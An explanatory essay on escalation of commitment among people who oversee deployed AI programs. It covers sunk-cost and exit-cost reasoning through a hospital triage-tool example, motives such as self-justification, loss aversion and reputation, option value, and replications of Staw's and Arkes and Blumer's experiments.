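# Escalation of commitment by people who oversee deployed AI programs

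## What escalation of commitment means for an AI program already in use

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. A common phrase for it is "throwing good money after bad". Organisational researchers have studied it since the late 1970s. According to *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which examines language models as decision-makers, scholars of finance, marketing, accounting and information systems have since studied it too.

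When an AI system in use at a hospital or a ministry falls short of the plan, someone has to decide whether to give it more money and more to do. Hardly any experiments have studied people in that position. Most of what researchers know about escalation of commitment comes from studies of loans, staffing decisions, product development and invented business cases, so any conclusion about AI programs rests partly on the assumption that the people who approve them behave as other investors do.

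### What counts as escalation

Persisting with a disappointing program is sometimes right, so a useful definition of escalation must pick out the cases where it is a mistake. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, reserve the term for cases in which the decision-maker keeps investing despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. Other writers use it more loosely, for any persistence with a failing course of action. Anyone judging the approval of an AI program needs the stricter sense, in which escalation means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, when a fresh assessment would not support it. A fresh assessment is the judgement of someone who has all the current information and no stake in the original decision.

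A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and decides to stay home. The other paid twelve dollars and wants to go to avoid wasting the money. But the twelve dollars are gone either way, and only costs and benefits that still depend on his choice should affect it. Arkes and Blumer call this influence of past spending the sunk cost effect. It is one of several causes of escalation. Another is self-justification, the wish to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right.

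An exit cost is what ending a program would cost in the future, for instance to rebuild the process that the program replaced. People confuse exit costs with sunk costs because both can make them feel they are in too deep to stop. The term "lock-in" adds to the confusion. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* notes that economists have used it for tendencies much like escalation. A procurement officer who worries about vendor lock-in, however, usually means the real cost of moving to another supplier. That cost is a good reason not to leave, up to its amount, but a sunk cost of any size is not.

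### Who decides, and what they decide

An overseer is a person or body with authority to expand, hold, restrict or stop an AI program, such as a minister, an executive, a board or a review committee. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025), writing as director of the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to let their heads delegate accountability for accepting risk to suitable officials, and to name a Chief AI Officer who would "champion" the agency's AI goals. Agencies must accelerate and scale their use of AI, but they must also have a plan to discontinue any high-impact AI (AI with potentially significant effects on the public) that performs below an appropriate level, and must stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. The same leaders are therefore responsible for both spreading AI and ending its use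 where it fails. Escalation becomes a danger when results are worrying but not poor enough to force a decision.

In hospitals, the overseer is often a committee. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, recommends a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts and patients that takes part in deployment, monitoring and evaluation. Such a committee has broad knowledge, but it may end up judging a program that its own members built or launched. Researchers have found that people reinvest more in a failing option when they chose it themselves, a pattern known as the responsibility effect. Rotation is meant to counter this effect by giving a later decision about a program to someone who did not make the earlier one.

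The most important decisions here are about expansion, which means giving a running AI program more users, money, data, tasks or autonomy. Some expansions come to overseers as a budget item to vote on, but others look like maintenance. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* describes a scheme for AI tools in heart medicine in which an oversight body approves the intended use and the eligible patients before deployment. A new software version, a new device, a shift in the patient population or a redesigned workflow should then trigger a reassessment. Under a rule like that, an upgrade that brings in a new group of patients goes back to the committee. Without such a rule, a program can grow through a series of small changes that nobody evaluated as an investment.

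Under the same scheme, the hospital chooses monitoring criteria in advance, including clinically important missed cases and a growing burden of false alarms. Such a criterion becomes a stop criterion when it has a measurable threshold and breaching that threshold triggers a halt or a review.

### A hospital with a triage tool

Suppose a hospital has spent $8 million on an AI triage tool, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, and the early results are disappointing. Expanding the tool to more departments would cost $3 million, with a 25% chance of returning $11 million and a 75% chance of returning nothing. Keeping the tool at its present size would neither make nor lose money, because its benefits just cover its running costs. Stopping would cost $2 million, because the hospital would have to restore its old process.

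Expanding has an expected value of −$0.25 million, which is the 25% chance of success times the $11 million return, minus the $3 million in new spending.

| Option | Expected value from today | The same, with the past $8 million subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | −$0.25 million | −$8.25 million |
| Hold | $0 | −$8 million |
| Stop | −$2 million | −$10 million |

Holding is the best option, and would be even if the hospital had spent $800,000 or $80 million instead of $8 million. The calculation leaves out that spending, and subtracting it, as the last column does, lowers every option by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

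The expansion would cost the hospital $3 million for a one-in-four chance of an $11 million return, and that chance is worth only $2.75 million. A board might still vote to expand because $11 million would exactly repay the $8 million already spent and the $3 million of new money, so the expansion looks like a chance to break even.

Past spending does matter indirectly, because it can make expansion cheaper. The $8 million bought software, connections to patient records and trained staff, which may be why expansion costs only $3 million. But that price already reflects the advantage, so a board that also treats the $8 million as an investment to protect is counting the advantage twice.

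The exit cost can also mislead a board, and this mistake is easier to defend because the cost is real. Expansion comes out $1.75 million ahead of stopping, so a proposal that offers only those two options will make a losing expansion look like the careful choice. The $2 million exit cost is a reason not to stop, but it is not a reason to expand, because holding also avoids it. Expansion may increase the exit cost, since a hospital that has replaced its old process in six departments has more to rebuild than one that has replaced it in two. The exit cost does not justify holding forever, either. If the tool were losing $500,000 a year with no prospect of improvement, four years of holding would use up the $2 million the hospital had saved by not stopping.

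### Justified persistence

If the chance of success in the example were 35%, expansion would have an expected value of plus $0.85 million, and the board should approve it, even though it would still fail about two times in three. This is justified persistence: continuing with a disappointing program because a fresh assessment supports doing so. The break-even chance of success is 3/11, or about 27%. Two boards could see equally poor early results and both vote to expand, but only one would be escalating if only the other had good reason to believe the odds were above break-even. The later outcome does not settle whether a board escalated, because an expansion approved at 25% was a bad bet even if it succeeds.

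The expected value depends heavily on the estimated chance of success, and past spending may distort that estimate. Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the chance that a company's radar-evading plane would be a financial success when a rival was already selling a better one. Students who read that the project was 90% complete gave an average of 41 out of 100, while those who read that the company had not yet started gave 34. Seven extra points would raise the triage expansion's estimated chance of success from 25% to 32%, and its expected value from a loss of $0.25 million to a gain of $0.52 million. Students judging an imaginary aircraft are in a very different position from a hospital board, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism helped to cause the decision to continue or followed from it. Still, a board could exclude the $8 million from its calculation and yet let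 that spending raise its estimate of the chance of success.

### Automation bias is a different error

The European Union's AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes automation bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too heavily, on the output of a high-risk AI system. A nurse who sees a grey, sweating patient but accepts the tool's low urgency score shows automation bias. A board that spends $3 million on expanding the tool after an audit found that it misses such patients may be escalating its commitment, even if no member has ever looked at a score.

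The two errors need different safeguards. Under Article 14, the people who carry out "human oversight" must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These powers are meant for people who work beside the system. They would let the nurse overrule a score or halt the tool on a night when it performs badly, but not change the expansion budget. The overseer, in the sense defined above, controls that budget and may work elsewhere.

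One error could make the other more likely, though this is an inference and not a finding. If nurses defer to the tool, they will record few disagreements with it, and a board that reads the records may take the small number as evidence that the tool works well.

### Finishing a project and using what one has bought

Sunk costs can affect two kinds of decision: whether to invest more in an unfinished project (a progress decision) and whether to use something already paid for (a utilisation decision). Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, distinguish them by whether the benefit requires further investment, and whether it is still pending or available immediately through use.

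Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip question is a clear utilisation case. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, and then found that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or sell either ticket. Although they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan.

The radar-evading plane is a progress case. Of 48 students who imagined that the project was 90% complete, 41 would spend the remaining money to finish it. Of 60 who imagined starting from nothing with the last $1 million of research funds, 10 would go ahead. This comparison is less clean than the one in the ski trip example, because $1 million buys the last tenth of a large project in one version and a whole small project in the other. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a $10 million plane and again found 10 of 60 in favour, but those students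 would have had to spend the full $10 million. A low remaining cost is a legitimate reason to finish a project, and it is nearly always present in progress decisions. It is a weak reason here because the rival's plane is faster and cheaper.

Roth and colleagues pooled about a hundred results of this kind. On average, the gap between people with high sunk costs and people with low or no sunk costs was 0.58 standard deviations for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sunk cost effect depended more clearly on time. It faded in utilisation decisions as more time passed after the payment, but in progress decisions it was strongest after a long delay between the first investment and the next.

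An AI program in daily use involves both utilisation and progress decisions. Whether triage nurses should keep consulting the tool, when a paper checklist might serve some patients better, is a utilisation decision. Whether to spend $3 million on more departments is a progress decision, because the $11 million is still pending and depends on new money. If the pattern that Roth and colleagues found holds for AI programs, the original purchase should have less influence over time on how staff use the tool and more on the board's funding votes. Their studies predate today's AI programs, however, and the effect on staff may not fade where there is an annual licence fee, because people are reminded of the expense every year.

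### What experiments, field data and case reports can establish

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students put more money into a failing investment when they were responsible for having chosen it. Random assignment lets researchers attribute this difference to the responsibility itself rather than to the kind of person who takes it on. The drawback of experiments is that they are less realistic. Most of the studies that Roth and colleagues reviewed used hypothetical scenarios, and in discussing progress decisions they count only three samples of non-students familiar with economic decision-making.

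Field data show whether an effect matters when money and careers are at stake. Kelly and Milkman cite research on banks in which executive turnover predicted de-escalation, meaning that banks reduced or ended their commitment to problem loans. But the banks did not replace executives at random, and a bank that has already decided to clean up its loans may hire new people to do it.

Case reports can show several causes working together, which simple experiments and loan data don't do well, but they are a poor way to determine which cause was decisive. In 1981, two United States senators argued for finishing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway because stopping would waste the money already invested, which one of them put at $1.1 billion. Arkes and Blumer open their paper with these statements as examples of sunk-cost reasoning, but acknowledge in a footnote that the senators may have had other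 motives. A historian could look for those motives and trace how they reinforced each other, but would have no otherwise identical project, with no money yet spent, to show what the senators would have said in that case.

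## Why overseers might keep approving, and when they would be right

A board that spends $3 million on expanding the triage tool, at a 25% chance of success, may want to justify its original purchase. It may also be trying to win back a loss, finish a rollout or protect somebody's career, or its members may like the tool. These explanations come from research on decisions outside AI programs. A single vote rarely shows which motive is at work, because they all lead to approval. The motives are easier to tell apart when a new person takes over the decision, because the newcomer will have only some of them.

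### Defending a choice, or liking it

Poor results from the triage tool suggest that buying it was a mistake. A chief AI officer who signed the contract can engage in self-justification, either by explaining the results away or by investing more in the hope of proving the purchase right. A successor who had no part in the purchase has no need to justify it. If self-justification is why overseers keep approving, the successor should be more willing to refuse the expansion after reading the same reports.

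A simpler explanation is that people choose what they like and go on liking it. The officer may have preferred this tool to its competitors from the start, and would rate it highly even if somebody else had signed the contract. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) argue in *Preference-based escalation* that such preferences account for the whole responsibility effect, since newcomers who favoured a failing option reinvested about as much as the people who had chosen it. On this view, a hospital gains nothing by replacing one enthusiast with another and would need a successor who likes the tool less. But the enthusiast may be right, because someone who compared five triage tools before buying one knows things about them that a sceptical newcomer does not.

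### Winning back a loss

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. In Tversky and Kahneman's version (*Advances in Prospect Theory*, 1992), people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the felt size of a loss is roughly its amount raised to the power 0.88. They also found that people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little.

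Suppose the board still measures gains and losses from the day before it bought the tool. Keeping the tool at its present size then means accepting a sure loss of $8 million. Stopping would feel the same if it cost nothing. Expanding offers a 25% chance of breaking even and a 75% chance of losing $11 million in total.

| | Holding: a sure loss of 8 | Expanding: a 75% chance of losing 11 |
|---|---|---|
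| Expected loss, in $ million | 8 | 0.75 × 11 = 8.25 |
| Felt loss, with the exponent of 0.88 | 6.23 | 0.75 × 8.25 = 6.19 |
| Felt loss, with weighted chances as well | 6.23 | 5.17 |

The figure 8.25 appears twice by coincidence, as the expected loss in the first row and as 11 to the power 0.88 in the second. Expanding has the larger expected loss but feels slightly better, because deepening a loss from 8 to 11 hurts less than in proportion to the amount added.

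That effect is weak by itself, and would change the board's decision only if the chance of success were between about 24% and the break-even point of 27%. The way people weight probabilities has a much larger effect. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, a 75% chance of failure counts as if it were about 63%, which leaves 37% for a rescue whose real chance is 25%. A board that judged this way would approve the expansion even at a 12% chance of success, when it would lose $1.7 million on average. If the board considers only expanding and stopping, it is even more inclined to expand, because the $2 million exit cost makes stopping a sure loss of $10 million, which feels like 7.59. These estimates come from people choosing between gambles, and hospital boards may differ, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

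A new overseer's decision depends on the point from which they measure gains and losses. Measured from today, the expansion has a 25% chance of gaining $8 million and a 75% chance of losing $3 million. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Using the stated probabilities, their model gives the possible gain a value of 1.56 and the possible loss a value of 4.44. Adjusting for how people weight probabilities narrows that gap but doesn't close it. A newcomer who measures from today would therefore vote no, even with the same tastes as the old board. But a finance director hired to close an $8 million budget deficit will measure from the same point as their predecessor. If loss avoidance is causing the continued approvals, replacing the overseer should stop them when the hospital also writes off the loss, but may fail when it doesn't.

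### Getting to the end

In the radar-evading plane story, the project that was 90% complete had also spent 90% of its budget, so the students' votes could have reflected either fact. *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (Hoelzl and Loewenstein, 2005) reports that when researchers varied the two separately, closeness to completion had a robust effect and past spending had none. People may favor a nearly complete project partly because finishing it costs little and partly because they want to reach the goal itself.

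If overseers keep approving a program because it is close to its goal, replacing them should make little difference, since a newcomer sees the same distance left to go. A running AI program has no natural end, but a rollout plan gives it one. A board that is not swayed by the $8 million already spent might still want to reach the last two of ten departments, even if the results from the first eight were poor.

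### Protecting a reputation

Economists have an explanation in which the overseer makes no error of reasoning. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) presents a model in which some executives are better than others at choosing projects, but nobody knows which ones. An executive learns that a project has failed before the firm does. If the executive ended it then, the firm would learn that the choice was wrong. Continuing makes the project appear, for a time, to be working.

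Suppose a hospital thinks its chief AI officer is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of programs. Good judges choose a workable program 80% of the time and poor ones 50%, and both hide half of their failures by continuing the program. Under Chulkov and Barron's formula, an officer who continues raises the hospital's belief that she is a good judge from 50% to about 55%. If she stops, it falls to 29%, so stopping a failed program would hurt her reputation even though it would help the hospital.

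If this explanation is right, decisions should change sharply after a handover, because a successor who ends the program exposes somebody else's mistake. In the model, the truth is eventually revealed, but an executive who has left by then escapes the penalty, so an overseer who expects to move on soon has more reason to continue. This incentive depends entirely on the officer knowing more than the hospital does. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, found experimentally that such unequal information plays a key role in when people escalate. Sending the tool's error reports to a committee at the same time as the officer might therefore remove much of the incentive.

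An overseer who stops a program can lose trust even with nothing to hide. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) told online participants about a choice another person had made in an imagined scenario, in which a product was nearly finished but a rival had a better one. The person had chosen either to complete the product or to cut the losses. Participants then decided how much of a small bonus to entrust to that person, who could return part of it. On average, they sent 60% of the bonus to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had quit. The greater trust in those who persisted had some basis, because in another experiment they returned about 15% more money.

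Dorison and colleagues found that persistence raised ratings of people's integrity and benevolence more than ratings of their ability. People who stop may therefore be penalized more for seeming to go back on their word than for having chosen badly. However, Umphres (2020) found that people who persisted after a prior investment also seemed more competent, and that the effect reversed when there was no prior investment. It is less clear whether people persist to win this approval. Dorison and colleagues found that people escalated about equally often whether or not others could see their choice, and suggest that people may have already internalized how others would judge them.

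Overseers may also keep approving a program because someone else could take it over. Hoelzl and Loewenstein had players pay ten cents a time to draw marbles from a cage that held one red marble, worth $7, and 99 worthless brown ones. Players drew for longer when they knew that another person could take over where they left off. If that person won, the first player would regret quitting too soon and perhaps feel some envy. A department could keep its AI program going for the same reason if it fears that a rival will inherit the program and make it work.

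### When a fresh assessment supports continuing

The marble game also shows how persistence can pay. Players did not put the brown marbles back, so every losing draw improved the odds of the next one. After 20 losing draws, the next draw cost ten cents and gave a one-in-80 chance of $7, which was worth only 8.75 cents on average. A player who considered only that draw would have quit with $5, but one who kept drawing until the red marble appeared or the money ran out would have left with $5.91 on average.

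The triage board is in a similar position if it can learn something before it commits the $3 million. Suppose its 25% chance of success is an average of two equally likely cases. Expansion would succeed 45% of the time if the tool has a fixable fault, and only 5% of the time otherwise. If a year of ordinary use will reveal which is true, the board can wait and expand only if the fault is fixable. Expansion would then have an expected value of $1.95 million. Since there is a 50% chance of reaching that point, the plan is worth $975,000 on average, whereas expanding today would lose $250,000.

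The $975,000 is option value, the worth of being able to decide later with better information. It grows with uncertainty. If the two chances of success were 35% and 15%, the same plan would be worth only $425,000. The hospital would lose this value by stopping the program, unless it could restart cheaply, so option value is a sound reason to continue a disappointing program.

Option value usually favours holding over expanding, because the same information arrives either way. But some faults show up only when staff use a tool on new kinds of patients. If only a trial in another department can reveal whether the tool is fixable, the board should be willing to pay up to $975,000 for the trial, even if it brings no other benefit. The trial would expand a disappointing program, but it would not be escalation. Desai and Chulkov make a similar distinction for information systems in *Escalation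 Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, with separate models for rational and irrational escalation. Under the strict definition, the rational kind is justified persistence.

Private information can justify persistence too. The chief AI officer may know that the vendor corrected a faulty data feed last week, while an outside critic has only last quarter's error rates. An executive in Chulkov and Barron's model uses the same advantage to hide a failure, so outsiders can't tell justified persistence from concealment until the officer shares the evidence. A successor's decision to stop the program doesn't prove that the officer was wrong to continue it, because the successor may lack information that would justify continuing.

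### The sceptical case about sunk costs

In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern Branwen argues that many apparent sunk-cost errors are reasonable. Branwen accepts that honouring sunk costs is a mistake in a simple model with known returns and free switching, but real choices rarely meet those conditions. Branwen quotes a 2007 paper by McAfee and colleagues, who point out that past spending usually carries information about a project's prospects. The exception is a project whose chance of success at the next step stays the same regardless of past spending. Someone who drops every project for a more promising one may also never finish anything or learn what any of the projects was worth.

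Branwen also draws on biology, where one theory held that animal parents favour their older offspring because they have invested more in them. The biologists Dawkins and Carlisle answered that older offspring need less further care, which is a reason to favour them regardless of past investment. In a later experiment, researchers removed four pups from litters of eight, and the mothers then defended their litters no more fiercely than mothers that had raised only four pups all along. If a board favours its oldest program and that program is also the cheapest to complete, an observer could wrongly attribute the board's choice to past investment.

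Branwen also asks for proof of harm. In one study, people's answers to sunk-cost questions correlated at only 0.13 with an index of 34 bad decisions and outcomes, from bounced cheques to bankruptcy.

These arguments have limits. Learning cannot explain Arkes and Blumer's ski trip, because a student who paid more for the Michigan trip learns nothing new about the Wisconsin trip, which the student already expects to enjoy more. Past spending can also be evidence for or against continuing. Eight million dollars without success may mean that success is near, or that the problem is harder than anyone thought, and McAfee and colleagues allow for both. The weak correlation with bad outcomes is also hard to interpret, because Branwen reports that answers to the sunk-cost questions in that research barely correlated with one another, and an unreliable measure will correlate weakly with almost anything.

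Branwen's concession that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organisations may matter more for AI overseers. People in these organisations spend other people's money, and a loss for the institution can still benefit the coalition that runs it. Branwen doubts that anyone can do much about this. Strict policing of projects might lead to paralysis. When one bank tried to eliminate the bias, its loan officers found ways around the rules, although the results seem to have improved overall. Hospitals and ministries may still have the problem, but these difficulties are reasons to choose remedies carefully.

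### "The next version will fix it"

The case for patience is stronger with AI programs, because the model inside a program can improve a great deal without any effort by the hospital. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can complete real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

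An overseer who said in late 2025 that better models were coming was right, but the timing was much harder to predict. On freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts a later leading model at 4.17% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, and Anthropic gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1. An overseer who was disappointed with Fable 5 and counted on the next version would have gained about two points from it, and then 23 more from the version after that. Some of the progress came from the set-up around the model. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and had a separate agent criticise its drafts. A hospital might need to do similar work on its own systems, and a score on freelance projects does little to predict whether a new model will recognise a heart attack when the patient's records arrive late.

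The forecast is also a convenient excuse, because there is always a next version and an overseer can accept every bad result without changing course. New York City's decision to keep a faulty chatbot for business owners online shows how long a public program can survive bad results. The overseer may be sincere, because past spending could raise hopes for the next model, as it seems to have raised the students' hopes for the plane.

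If models in general are improving, a rival vendor's triage tool will probably improve too, so the forecast is a reason to want some triage tool next year, but not necessarily this one. A hospital board that expects a fix in June has good reason to wait and test it then, but little reason to pay to add more departments in March.

A dated prediction, written down before the result, is a better test. "The next version will be much better" rules out almost nothing. An overseer could instead predict, with 80% confidence, that by June 30 the updated tool will miss fewer than 2% of urgent cases among the hospital's own patients. One failure would prove little, since justified 80% confidence still means being wrong one time in five. But if that confidence were justified each time, three such predictions about separate upgrades would all fail less than 1% of the time. After three failures, the board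 should stop relying on the overseer's confidence.

Overseers should also state in the prediction who will measure the result. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an automated judge, adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of the newer GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. A hospital that let similar software decide whether an upgrade had worked could mistake a failed prediction for a successful one.

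Making the prediction public may also protect the overseer's reputation. According to Georgetown University, Kristal and Dorison (2024) found that leaders can abandon a failing project and keep people's trust if they have publicly pledged to change course under a stated condition. An overseer who announced in March that the hospital would withdraw the tool if it missed the June target would be keeping a promise by withdrawing it.

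## Laboratory experiments on responsibility and sunk costs, and their replications

The best-known experiments on escalation of commitment involve invented companies, aircraft and ski trips, not AI programs. They still bear on AI because much of the advice about failing projects rests on them. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon point out in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* that two of the main prescriptions came primarily from research on students in controlled settings. One of these is rotation, which means bringing in a new decision-maker. If people don't cling harder to options they chose themselves, a hospital has much less reason to replace the person overseeing its AI program.

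### Staw's two divisions

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes an experiment in which business students imagined making an investment decision for a company whose income was falling. The directors had agreed to put extra money into developing either Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students looked at both divisions' declining results and chose one. Others read that somebody else had already chosen.

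All of them then saw five more years of results. In one version, the chosen division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and in the second version these results were reversed. Finally, each student had $20 million to divide between the two divisions.

The design therefore has four groups, with students either responsible for the choice or not, and the results either good or bad. Staw found an interaction, meaning the effect of one condition depended on the other. Students gave the chosen division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had failed. Arkes and Blumer note that students who felt responsible put more into an option that had failed than into one that had succeeded, although one would expect the reverse.

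Giving money to a failing division is not necessarily a mistake, since a division with poor products may need development money more than one whose products already sell. But all the students with bad results saw the same figures, so the amount given by those who had not made the first choice roughly shows what a fresh assessment would recommend. The extra money given by students who had made the first choice is the evidence of escalation.

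The students also had to spend the whole $20 million, so they could not hold money back or stop investing, and giving more to one division meant giving less to the other. A hospital board that is unsure about its triage tool can keep the $3 million in the bank. Staw's experiment can't show how often a board responsible for choosing the tool would do so.

### Choosing an option or preferring it

Staw randomly assigned students to choose a division or accept someone else's choice, but he could not randomize whether they preferred the division they ended up with. People who choose a division usually pick the one they think is better, whereas some people who don't choose would have picked the other one.

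Suppose that anyone who favours a failing division gives it $12 million, and anyone who favours its rival gives it $8 million, regardless of who made the first choice. The students who made that choice themselves all favour the failing division, so they each give it $12 million. If the other students are evenly split between the two divisions, they give it $10 million on average. The $2 million difference would look like an effect of responsibility, even though responsibility influenced nobody.

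Schulz-Hardt and colleagues based their preference account on two experiments, which measured how long people persisted as well as how much they reinvested. Responsible participants favoured the chosen course more strongly, but responsibility had no further effect once the analysis controlled for that preference. Newcomers who liked the option also persisted with it about as long as the people who had chosen it.

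Defenders of self-justification could reply that needing to justify a choice may make someone like it more. Responsibility would then affect reinvestment partly through that liking, and controlling for it would remove some of the effect the researchers were looking for. This reply is stronger if participants state their preference after choosing than if they state it before. It also does not easily explain why people who had nothing to justify reinvested just as much.

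The preference account also has a gap. A steady preference for one division should raise investment after good results as well as bad ones, but Staw's responsible students stood out after bad results. Perhaps good results persuade everyone to invest, including those who would have chosen the other division, so differences in preference only show when results are poor. That seems plausible, but the two experiments did not establish it.

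### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's story into Polish and recruited 425 people by word of mouth, through social media and from a paid online panel. They excluded anyone who finished the survey in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000. This left 365 people, a sample about 50% larger than Staw's.

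Responsibility made almost no difference (F = 0.05, p = 0.83), and there was no sign of Staw's interaction (F = 0.15, p = 0.70). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, so chance alone could easily produce results like these. Participants gave roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more to the division that had done well. Białek and colleagues call this last result consistent with Staw, which is hard to reconcile with Arkes and Blumer's account, in which Staw's responsible students gave more after failure.

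If the four groups had about 90 people each, the published statistics imply that the overall effect of responsibility was probably no larger than 0.23 standard deviations in either direction. The estimate of the interaction is less precise because it is a difference between two differences, and the data are compatible with an interaction of up to about half a standard deviation. The study therefore makes a large effect of the kind Staw reported unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one that a hospital might still care about.

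Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the failure to replicate. The survey had no comprehension checks, so some participants may have missed who made the first decision. But people who weren't trying would probably have split the money evenly, and only 40 did. Excluding them barely changed the results. Participants also paid enough attention to the divisions' performance to favour the more successful one.

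In Staw's experiment, the responsible students wrote a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication because Staw's hypothesis does not mention it, and because writing about a decision improves memory of the information behind it. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to isolate responsibility. But an official who buys an AI system usually does write a justification, often a long one signed by a colleague. If writing the justification produced some of the commitment in Staw's experiment, the replication removed the part that most resembles procurement.

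Białek and colleagues also considered whether their participants had adopted the previous executive's choice as their own. They cite Olivola (2018) on an "interpersonal" sunk cost effect, in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had spent time and money making it. This inherited commitment would erase the gap between the groups by raising investment in both. They reject the explanation because it predicts more money for the failing division than for the successful one, and they found the opposite. Some inherited commitment might still have narrowed the successful division's lead without reversing it. That would weaken the case for rotation, because a successor could take on the predecessor's commitment.

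Other studies have had mixed results. *Vicarious entrapment* lists two studies from the 1980s, besides Staw's, in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. Białek and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, and a 2017 experiment that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little evidence of escalation in decisions about advertising and product design, based on seven comparisons with 365 subjects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 replication, which concerned changes of responsibility, also had mixed results.

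*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility. The researchers preregistered the work, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out whichever comparison happened to succeed. The results support Staw more than the Polish study's did, but they don't fully confirm his original finding.

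Some of the disagreement may come from treating responsibility as necessary for escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested the proposal that escalation requires a free choice, responsibility for the outcome and bad results. Among 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary. People can evidently escalate without having chosen the project, and a review that checks only whether the original buyer is still involved will miss those cases.

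Together, these studies suggest that the responsibility effect appears in some settings but is less dependable than its reputation. Rotation may still be worth trying, but Staw's experiment alone isn't enough reason for a hospital to rely on it.

### The radar-evading plane, told about somebody else

In the version of Arkes and Blumer's plane scenario described earlier, the student was president of the airline company, and most students said they would finish the project if it was 90% complete. To test whether students would judge somebody else's investment differently, Arkes and Blumer then rewrote the story about a company called Acme Airlines.

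| Who owns the project | Would spend the money when the project is 90% complete | Would spend it when the project has not started |
|---|---|---|
| The student, as president | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme Airlines | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

In this experiment, the sunk cost effect persisted even though the students had no stake in the project. Nearly two-thirds advised Acme to finish the inferior plane, and hardly any advised starting it. Outside reviewers of AI programs may likewise be influenced by a program's past spending, even if they have no stake in it.

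Arkes and Blumer compared the two figures for the nearly finished plane, 85% and 64%, and concluded that students were more prone to the sunk cost effect when they imagined being president. That conclusion may be too strong, because imagining oneself as president also raised support for the plane that nobody had started, from 5% to 17%. Past investment multiplied the odds of a yes by nearly the same amount in both versions, about 29 for the president and about 31 for Acme. Imagining being president may simply have made students more willing to build planes. The Acme figure is imprecise because it depends on two students who said yes, and the wording of that version also changed partway through from "Acme" to "your company" and "should you invest".

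This weak result for personal involvement can be consistent with Staw's stronger one, because the two experiments varied different things. 80,000 Hours' *Good generals let their soldiers die in vain* (2012) quotes a distinction drawn by Bornstein and Chapman in 1995. Varying who made the first investment changes the later decision, while varying only whether the participant or a third party faces the present decision has less effect or none. On that reading, an overseer's own history with a program matters more than whose program it is. The failed replications make the effect of who made the first investment less certain than it was in 1995.

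### Avoiding waste

Arkes and Blumer thought that people let sunk costs influence their decisions because they don't want to appear wasteful, even to themselves. To isolate this motive, they described two identical TV dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other at the full price of $5. A guest cancels after both are cooked, and the host must throw one away. Most students had no preference, which is sensible because neither choice could save any money. But 21 students chose to eat the $5 dinner, and two chose the $3 one.

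Another scenario is closer to the position of a hospital that has recently bought software. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a computerised press for $10,000, which would work 50% faster than their present one at about half the cost. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) said they would buy the competitor's press, compared with 43 of 81 (53%) when it had gone on a new press. Some who refused explained that they already had a good, new and expensive press.

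Here the sunk cost made people spend less, because they stuck with what they already owned. Whether that leads to too much spending or too little depends on what they are offered. A hospital could make the same mistake by turning down a cheap and clearly better triage tool because it had installed the old one in the spring, and the mistake would not appear as overspending in its accounts.

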